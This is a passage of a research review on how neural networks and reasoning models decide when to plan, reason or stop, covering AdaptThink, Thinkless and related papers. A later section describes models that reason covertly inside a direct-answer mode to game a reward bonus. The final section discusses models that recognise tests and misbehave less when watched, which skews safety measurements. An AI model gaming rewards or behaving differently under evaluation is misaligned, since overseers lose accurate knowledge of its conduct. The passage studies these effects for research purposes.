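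This penalty leads the two networks to learn different things. The default network has to be simple, so it learns the responses that are right most often. The control network learns the exceptions, and departs from the default only where that brings enough reward. Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent to navigate to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, with one goal more common than the other. The default network learned to ignore the cue, and when the researchers disabled the control network, the agent always went to the more common goal.

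They found the same division in the Stroop task, in which people see colour words in coloured letters and either read the word or name the colour. Reading is more practised, so naming the colour is harder when the two conflict. The default network attended only to the word. The two networks' policies differed most when the agent had to name a colour that conflicted with the word. The agent was also slowest on these trials, as people are.

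The agent does choose at run time here, because the same weights produce word reading or colour naming depending on the cue. But the cue explicitly tells the agent which feature of the stimulus to report, much as in the recurrent networks that judged either motion or colour. The division between the two networks also depends partly on the design, since the researchers applied the complexity penalty to only one of them. And the agent saves no computation by following its habits, because both networks run at every step.

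The control network may not contain a selector. Its policy produces every action, including those that agree with the default policy. The divergence between the two policies shows when an override has occurred, but researchers calculate it from the outputs, so it need not correspond to any variable inside the network that causes the override. Researchers could look for such a variable by patching the control network's state from one trial into another with the same word and colour but a different task cue.

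Moskovitz and colleagues also trained their agent on Binz and colleagues' decision problems with ranked attributes. With the usual penalties, the agent relied on one attribute. When the researchers reduced the penalty for departing from the default, the control network used several attributes, while the default network still relied on one. The agent then contained both strategies, and the penalty determined which one its behaviour followed. But the penalty was a setting of the training objective, and no single trained agent was given a new penalty and changed its strategy to match.

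### Learning when to plan

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a network that has to decide at each step whether more thinking is worth the time. It must find a hidden goal in a maze on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges connect. After reaching the goal, it starts again from a random place and has to return as often as possible. Each maze lasts 20 seconds, and then the walls and the goal change.

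The network can move in one of four directions or imagine a route. It imagines a route by picking moves from its own policy and predicting where they would lead, stopping after eight moves or when the imagined route reaches the goal. It then receives the route as an extra input, along with whether the route reached the goal. A real move takes 400 milliseconds and an imagined route takes 120, so imagining a route saves time if it shortens the journey by more than 0.3 moves on average.

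The network learned when to plan by training on 8 million mazes to maximise the number of times it reached the goal. Its weights then stayed fixed. It chose to imagine a route on about 30% of steps, more often when it was far from the goal or had just started a new journey.

Several interventions show that these choices were useful:

- Right after the network first found the goal, Jensen and colleagues forced it to imagine a given number of routes before returning. The more routes it imagined, the fewer moves it needed, up to at least 15 routes.
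- When they withheld the results of the imagined routes from the network, most of this benefit disappeared, so the extra processing steps alone didn't explain it.
- An imagined route that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the route's first move, and one that failed made it less likely.
- Preventing the network from planning reduced the number of rewards. So did keeping the number of imagined routes the same but shuffling their timing.

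The shuffling result is the most relevant here. If planning were equally useful everywhere, its timing wouldn't matter, so the network must have planned more in situations where planning helped.

This is the clearest of these examples of a network weighing at run time whether planning is worth the time, since it spends more time on some situations than on others with the same weights. The network's probability of planning also works much like a selector, because it determines whether the next step is real or imagined. However, Jensen and colleagues designed this part of the system, and training only taught the network how to use it. The network also has only one way to plan, so it chooses how much to plan rather than which method to use. It uses each imagined route to revise a single policy, instead of computing a habitual answer and a planned answer and picking one.

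The match with people is weaker. Jensen and colleagues had 94 people navigate the same kind of maze and estimated how long they thought before each move. Like the network, people thought longer when they were far from the goal and at the start of a journey. Across individual moves, a person's thinking time had a correlation of 0.19 with the network's probability of planning, which explains about 3.5% of the variation. Distance from the goal alone gave a higher correlation of 0.27. After the researchers accounted for distance, the correlation with the network was 0.07, still more than chance would produce. Most of the variation in people's thinking times remains unexplained.

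### Learning when to stop

An older technique lets a network control how much it computes without imagining actions. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a recurrent network process the same input several times before moving on to the next. Each pass produces a halting value between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these values add up to about 1. If the values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops after the third pass. Its output is an average of the three passes, weighted by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, with the last weight reduced so that the total is 1. Training adds a small penalty for each extra pass, so the network learns to continue only when this improves its answer enough to outweigh the penalty.

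This is learned stopping rather than a choice of method, because every pass applies the same weights. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. A recurrent network could in principle do something different on its fifth pass than on its first, and a model that writes out its reasoning has much more room to do so. But the number of passes doesn't show whether this has happened, because an input that takes three passes and one that takes ten may have gone through the same procedure for different lengths of time or through different procedures. To tell which, researchers would have to compare how the answers depend on the input, or patch the state after a given pass and see whether the patch changes only when the network stops or also what it computes next.

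## Do reasoning models choose how to solve a problem?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens, before it gives its answer. It can write more steps for some problems than for others, and it can change its approach partway through, because every token it writes becomes input for the next. Special tokens usually mark the start and end of these steps, so a single early token can determine whether the model reasons at length or answers immediately.

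### Who makes the choice?

In some systems, the user chooses whether the model reasons. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) mentions models that follow a "reasoning on/off" setting in the prompt. This setting is an explicit cue, much like the motion or colour cue given to the recurrent networks.

In other systems, a separate router reads the request and passes it to one of several models, so the selector is outside the network that solves the problem. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as a commercial example, with a router that outsiders can't inspect.

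A model can also make the choice itself, using the same weights that produce the answer. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) treats reasoning as a tool that the model may call or skip. In *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026), an agent chooses at every turn between written reasoning and a short block of internal vectors. Some methods can closely resemble an outside router. In one set-up in *HRBench* (2026), a model first runs briefly without reasoning, just to label the problem as needing full reasoning, a limited reasoning budget or a direct answer, and a second run follows that label.

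### Teaching a model when to reason

In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first tested whether reasoning always helps. They made a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion weights skip its reasoning by closing its reasoning block immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems in five levels of difficulty, skipping reasoning slightly raised accuracy on the easiest level and made little difference on the next two. Reasoning clearly helped only on harder problems.

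They then trained the model to make the choice with its first token, which either closes the block or starts to reason. Each response earns 1 point if its answer is correct, plus a bonus δ if it skipped the reasoning. Training therefore favours skipping on a problem when

(accuracy without reasoning) + δ > (accuracy with reasoning),

provided that the left side also exceeds the original model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.05. If reasoning solves a problem 90% of the time, skipping pays when it succeeds 86% of the time but not when it succeeds 80% of the time.

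The original model almost never skips its reasoning, so ordinary training would have found no examples of skipping to reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of the training responses to begin with reasoning and half to skip it. This brought response length on MATH-500 below 2,000 tokens, whereas without it the length fell only to about 3,500 and then slowly rose again. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical version of the same requirement, in which thinking emerges only if the starting model already contains behaviours that thinking can trigger.

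Fang and colleagues used two control tokens, one for short answers and one for long ones. They first trained their model to imitate long answers from a large reasoning model and short answers from a model built for concise mathematics. They then trained it with a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 1 − γ for a correct long one and −1 for a wrong answer. If short answers are correct with probability p and long ones with probability q, their average rewards are 2p − 1 and (2 − γ)q − 1, so short answers have the higher average reward when p > (1 − γ/2)q.

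At first the model collapsed into the short mode, and within 120 training steps the number of long responses had dropped below ten. The standard training method, GRPO, samples several responses to a problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It also averages the training signal over the tokens of each response, so the control token has about a thousandth of the weight in a 1,000-token response and a ten-thousandth in a 10,000-token one. Short responses therefore change the choice of mode much faster than long ones. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the control token the same weight regardless of response length. The share of long responses then rose at first, because they were more accurate, and fell later as the short ones improved.

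In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) explain why collapse is so common. When one mode earns slightly more reward, the model uses it more often, so training reinforces it more, until the other modes disappear. The researchers kept three modes in use by adding a term to the training signal that favours underused modes, and by counting any answer that exceeded its mode's token limit as wrong. An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a number puzzle whose problems were all about equally hard. Neither mode had an advantage that varied from problem to problem, so training did not reward keeping both.

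The table shows results for models with 1.5 billion weights, and the numbers in brackets are average response lengths in tokens. Both methods started from the same DeepSeek model, but the two papers tested it under different settings, so results are comparable only within each group of three rows. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and AIME contains much harder competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
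|---|---|---|---|
| Always reasons | 79.0% (978) | 80.6% (4,887) | 29.4% (12,073) |
| Never reasons | 69.8% (280) | 67.2% (658) | 14.0% (2,190) |
| AdaptThink | 83.1% (480) | 82.0% (1,782) | 31.0% (6,679) |
| Always reasons | 83.5% (1,919) | 86.1% (5,675) | 28.0% (18,063) |
| Separate concise model | 85.7% (447) | 76.0% (721) | 11.3% (1,128) |
| Thinkless | 84.2% (624) | 81.8% (2,555) | 27.3% (7,099) |

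AdaptThink skipped reasoning on 87% of GSM8K problems, 77% of MATH-500 problems and 40% of AIME problems. Thinkless skipped it on 87% of GSM8K problems, 48% of MATH-500 problems and no AIME problems.

### How much of the gain comes from choosing?

Most of AdaptThink's improvement in accuracy probably comes from extra training, which the model in the "always reasons" row did not have. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that trains a model to reason more briefly but never to skip reasoning. It raised average accuracy by 2.0 points, against 2.4 for AdaptThink and 5.5 for AdaptThink with the bonus δ set to zero. The benefit of choosing is mainly shorter responses. AdaptThink shortened them by 53% on average, against 25% for the method that never skips reasoning.

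A model's responses can get shorter without the model choosing to skip reasoning. Thinkless reasoned on every AIME problem, yet its responses to them were 61% shorter than the original model's.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, make this easier to examine, because they trained AdaptThink, Thinkless and a successor of their own from the same starting model. The successor adds a bonus for correct short answers without lowering the training signal for correct long ones, and gives the control token ten times its usual weight. These are their results with 1.5 billion weights:

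| Method | MATH-500 | Reasoning skipped | AIME 2024 | Reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reasons | 80.4% (10,441) | 0% | 25.7% (35,829) | 0% |
| Never reasons | 60.4% (2,320) | 100% | 9.1% (10,751) | 100% |
| Outside router | 76.7% (3,862) | 82% | 19.8% (28,305) | 31% |
| AdaptThink | 81.1% (4,341) | 69% | 25.6% (22,819) | 4% |
| Thinkless | 78.5% (4,473) | 71% | 24.5% (25,294) | 3% |
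| Xu and colleagues | 84.6% (4,176) | 70% | 28.1% (23,258) | 4% |

The successor is the most accurate of the three, although its own designers made the comparison. All three skip reasoning about equally often, so its advantage must come from better answers or from better choices about when to skip reasoning, but the totals don't distinguish between the two.

They do allow a rough estimate of where the savings come from. If skipping reasoning on some problems were the only change, and each mode kept its average length, the successor would use about 4,770 tokens on MATH-500 and 34,900 on AIME. By this estimate, choosing when to reason accounts for about 90% of the tokens saved on MATH-500 but only 7% of those saved on AIME, where the model nearly always reasons but does so more briefly. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because the problems that still get reasoning tend to be those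 that need more of it.

A similar calculation tests whether a model reasons on the problems that need it. If a model reasons on a random 40% of problems, its accuracy should be 40% of the way from its accuracy when it never reasons to its accuracy when it always does. A model that chooses well should do better.

Kim and colleagues' experiment suits this test because they trained only the first token. They first fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers in both modes, then rewarded whichever first token led to more correct answers on each problem. I calculated the last column of this table, which shows the equivalent random choice, from the accuracies they report for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

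| Stage | Problems | Share with reasoning | Accuracy | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | MATH-500 | 53.5% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| After fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | 59.2% | 54.0% | 54.4% |
| After fine-tuning | AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| After first-token training | MATH-500 | 25.0% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| After first-token training | AIME 2024 | 56.4% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
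| After first-token training | AIME 2025 | 53.1% | 42.5% | 44.2% |

After fine-tuning, the model could use both modes but chose between them no better than chance. The smaller model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on both modes showed the same pattern. Its accuracy was within half a point of a random mixture of the two modes on all three problem sets. *Ada-RS* (2026) reports something similar for a model that calls tools, which reasoned roughly half the time after fine-tuning and every time after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

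First-token training taught Qwen3-8B to choose usefully when to reason on MATH-500, but not on AIME. Reasoning raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.4% to 74.4%, so the model needed it to solve roughly half of the problems. With perfect choices, reasoning on 56% of the problems could have brought accuracy close to 74%, but the model scored 53%. A smaller model, Exaone4-1.2B, did better, beating a random mixture of the two modes by 4 to 5 points on all three sets, though it was already 2 to 3 points ahead before first-token training. These comparisons are approximate because training may also have changed how accurate each mode is.

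AdaptThink remains more accurate than Kim and colleagues' method on a shared model, at about fifty times the training cost by their estimate.

### When the label and the behaviour come apart

A control token comes closer to the definition of a selector than anything researchers have found in ordinary language models. The model computes it from the input, both modes share it, and the rest of the response depends on it. Researchers can also intervene on it by typing in the other token, as Fang and colleagues did to test the two modes after the warm-up. But the designers built this selector in, and training only taught the model when to use each setting.

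The token selects a strategy only as long as the modes stay different. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes models that start in direct-answer mode but reason at length anyway, so they get both the bonus for skipping reasoning and the accuracy that reasoning brings. One remedy is to limit the length of direct answers, but a single limit low enough to block hidden reasoning on simple questions is too low for genuine direct answers to complex ones. The paper instead sets a limit for each question based on the length of the final solution that the model writes after reasoning.

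Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden reasoning by measuring the share of direct answers that contained words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". In the model with 7 billion weights, this share rose from 0.9% to 4.2% after training. In the smaller model, it stayed at about 8%.

The modes can also become more alike when there is no bonus to exploit. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) finds that training on correctness alone pushes a model towards its thinking mode. Among responses to the same problem, the reinforced ones resembled the thinking mode more than the penalised ones did, and a single training step shifted the model's activations towards that mode.

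### Difficulty or familiarity?

The models reason more on harder problem sets, but those sets also differ in style. AIME problems, for example, have a recognisable style, and a model could learn to reason whenever a problem is written that way.

Xu and colleagues' results offer some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The outside router skipped reasoning on about 82% of MATH-500 problems and 31% of AIME 2024 problems, whether the solver had 1.5 or 7 billion weights. AdaptThink skipped reasoning on 69% of MATH-500 problems and 4% of AIME problems with the smaller solver, and on 78% and 12% with the larger one. So a model that learns from its own successes adjusts to what it can do, whereas this router responded only to the problem. Still, each model might have learned which surface features went with its own success in training.

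The choice should also depend on how much reasoning helps, not just on difficulty, because reasoning may not help at all on the hardest problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared models with and without reasoning on puzzles that varied in size but kept the same rules. On small puzzles the models without reasoning did as well or better, on medium ones reasoning helped, and on the largest ones both failed completely. (Newer models may not fail until the puzzles are larger.) Under AdaptThink's rule, a model should skip reasoning on a problem that it would solve 3% of the time with reasoning and never without, because the 0.05 bonus for skipping is more than the 0.03 it would gain on average by reasoning. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' smaller model skipped reasoning on 40% of AIME problems and their larger one on only 6%.

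In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) separated difficulty from familiarity more directly. They trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes from one maze generator. Each maze came with a trace, a record of every step that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to find the shortest path. The number of steps measures the maze's difficulty exactly. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and it wrote longer traces for mazes that needed more search. On mazes from some other generators, the length of its traces was unrelated to difficulty.

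The easiest problems were grids with no walls. The model solved only 5 of 100, and on some it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it requires. Their evidence supports this for a small model that learned by imitating traces. It is weaker evidence about large reasoning models, which are trained on far more varied problems and rewarded for correct answers. A model that fails at a task may also produce traces of any length, so the results for empty grids partly reflect its failure to solve them.

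A long reasoning trace from a large model can mean that the model is doing more work or that it is having trouble with the problem. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to MATH-500 by length into ten equal groups. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its third and fourth shortest groups but only 44.4% in its longest. The accuracy of a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell from 91.1% to 24.4%, while QwQ-32B's declined much less. Harder problems produce both longer traces and more errors, so this pattern doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Showing that would require comparing long and short attempts at the same problem.

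Length may also not capture everything that changes with difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tracked models' internal states as they wrote and measured how direct a path those states took. The directness of the path still varied with difficulty after adjusting for length. In competitive programming, this relationship distinguished reasoning models from matched ordinary ones, but it was weaker in other subjects. This suggests that a harder problem can change a model's computation as well as prolong it, but the shape of the path doesn't show which procedure the model used.

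### Code or text

Choosing between writing a program and reasoning in words is closer to choosing a method. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, fine-tuned models on GSM8K problems, with half of the solutions written in Python and half in ordinary language. In one version, each problem had only one kind of solution, while in the other each had both.

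When each training problem had only one kind of solution, code or words, the models became increasingly certain which to use, strongly preferring code for some new problems and words for others. They had apparently learned to be confident about a choice without learning a good reason for it, although their behaviour resembled matching methods to problems. The researchers had balanced the two kinds only across the whole dataset, and nothing in it explained why a particular problem had one kind of solution. When every problem had both kinds, the models' preferences stayed more balanced.

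A strong preference for one strategy can hurt a model that gets several attempts at a problem. Suppose only code solves a certain problem. In ten attempts, a model that picks code half the time has a 99.9% chance of trying it at least once, while a model that picks words 99% of the time has less than a 10% chance. Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern. With one kind of solution per problem, accuracy on the first attempt kept improving, while the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeded rose and then fell sharply. A balanced preference avoids that loss, but the model still isn't choosing a strategy to suit the problem.

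They examined the cause in a simpler task, where a model had to follow a chain of links from a start to a target, picking the right branch at the first step. During training, the models became highly confident in their picks, whether right or wrong. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could change the branch they picked, which is fairly direct evidence that irrelevant wording can drive a choice. When the researchers reversed the solutions to run from the target back to the start, which involved no choice, the models soon solved nearly every problem. No comparable test seems to exist for control tokens, but an easy problem written in the style of a competition would make a good one.

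### Changing approach midway

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "alternatively" and start on something else. Some of these switches are just repetition. Zhang and colleagues show a model working out how far apart two cars will be after two hours if one drives at 60 miles per hour and the other at 70. It found the difference of 10 miles per hour almost immediately, but went on for more than 2,600 tokens before it answered 20 miles. At one point it raised the possibility that the faster car was still catching up.

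Other evidence suggests that switching strategies often doesn't make up for a bad start. According to Oh and Gobet, Luo and colleagues found that models lost nearly 20% of their performance when they began with a poor approach, and seldom recovered. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* reports that models changed strategy more often where their internal paths varied more with difficulty. This suggests that models switch in response to hard problems, but it doesn't show that switching helps solve them.

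To test whether a model uses what it learned from a failed approach, one could stop it when it abandons the approach, then compare letting it continue with giving it the same number of tokens for a fresh attempt. If continuing works better, the model must be using something from the failed attempt. If the two work equally well, the switch only restarts the search. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough, because a model's account of its method may not match its computation, as when Claude explains how it does arithmetic.

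### Can a model tell what it will need?

To choose well before it starts, a model needs an estimate of whether it will succeed without reasoning. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) compared ways to get this estimate. Prompting the model for it often worked poorly, while methods that read the model's internal states did better but were unstable. The states therefore seem to contain information about difficulty that the model's answers don't reflect well and that the model may not use.

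Kim and colleagues' first token provides a more natural test, because the model acts on it. They found that the probability the model assigned to the short mode only weakly predicted how often it was right, and that the strength of the relationship varied between problem sets. When a related model used the short mode for only the 62 MATH-500 problems with the highest short-mode probability, its overall accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.6% when it reasoned on every problem. Using the short mode for 155 problems lowered accuracy to 82.2%. The probability can therefore identify some of the easiest problems, but not much more.

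Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can monitor their own activations at all. They chose a direction in a model's internal states and gave the model example sentences, each labelled by how strongly it activated that direction. The model then had to label new sentences or produce activity of a requested kind. Models could do both to some extent, and did better with more examples and with directions that had a clear meaning or accounted for much of the variation in activity. The researchers concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. But if a direction tracks something visible in the sentence, such as its tone, a model could learn the labels by reading the sentence, without monitoring its activations.

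### When the model recognises a test

A model can also change its behaviour in response to signs of a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that awareness of evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They judged this from the model's written reasoning, so the model could have recognised tests more often than it mentioned them. They also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to misbehave covertly.

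This makes it harder to infer how a model behaves in use from how it behaves in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it suspects a test 2% of the time, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it suspects one 20.6% of the time, they will measure 8.1%, even though the model is no safer. If it recognised every test, they would measure 1%, while the rate in ordinary use could still be 10%.

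As with any choice that depends on the input, a model's behaviour in one setting is little evidence of its behaviour in another if the model can tell the two apart. Testers can make their tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or they can alter the model's belief that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough, because a lower count could mean that it recognises fewer tests or only that it writes about them less.
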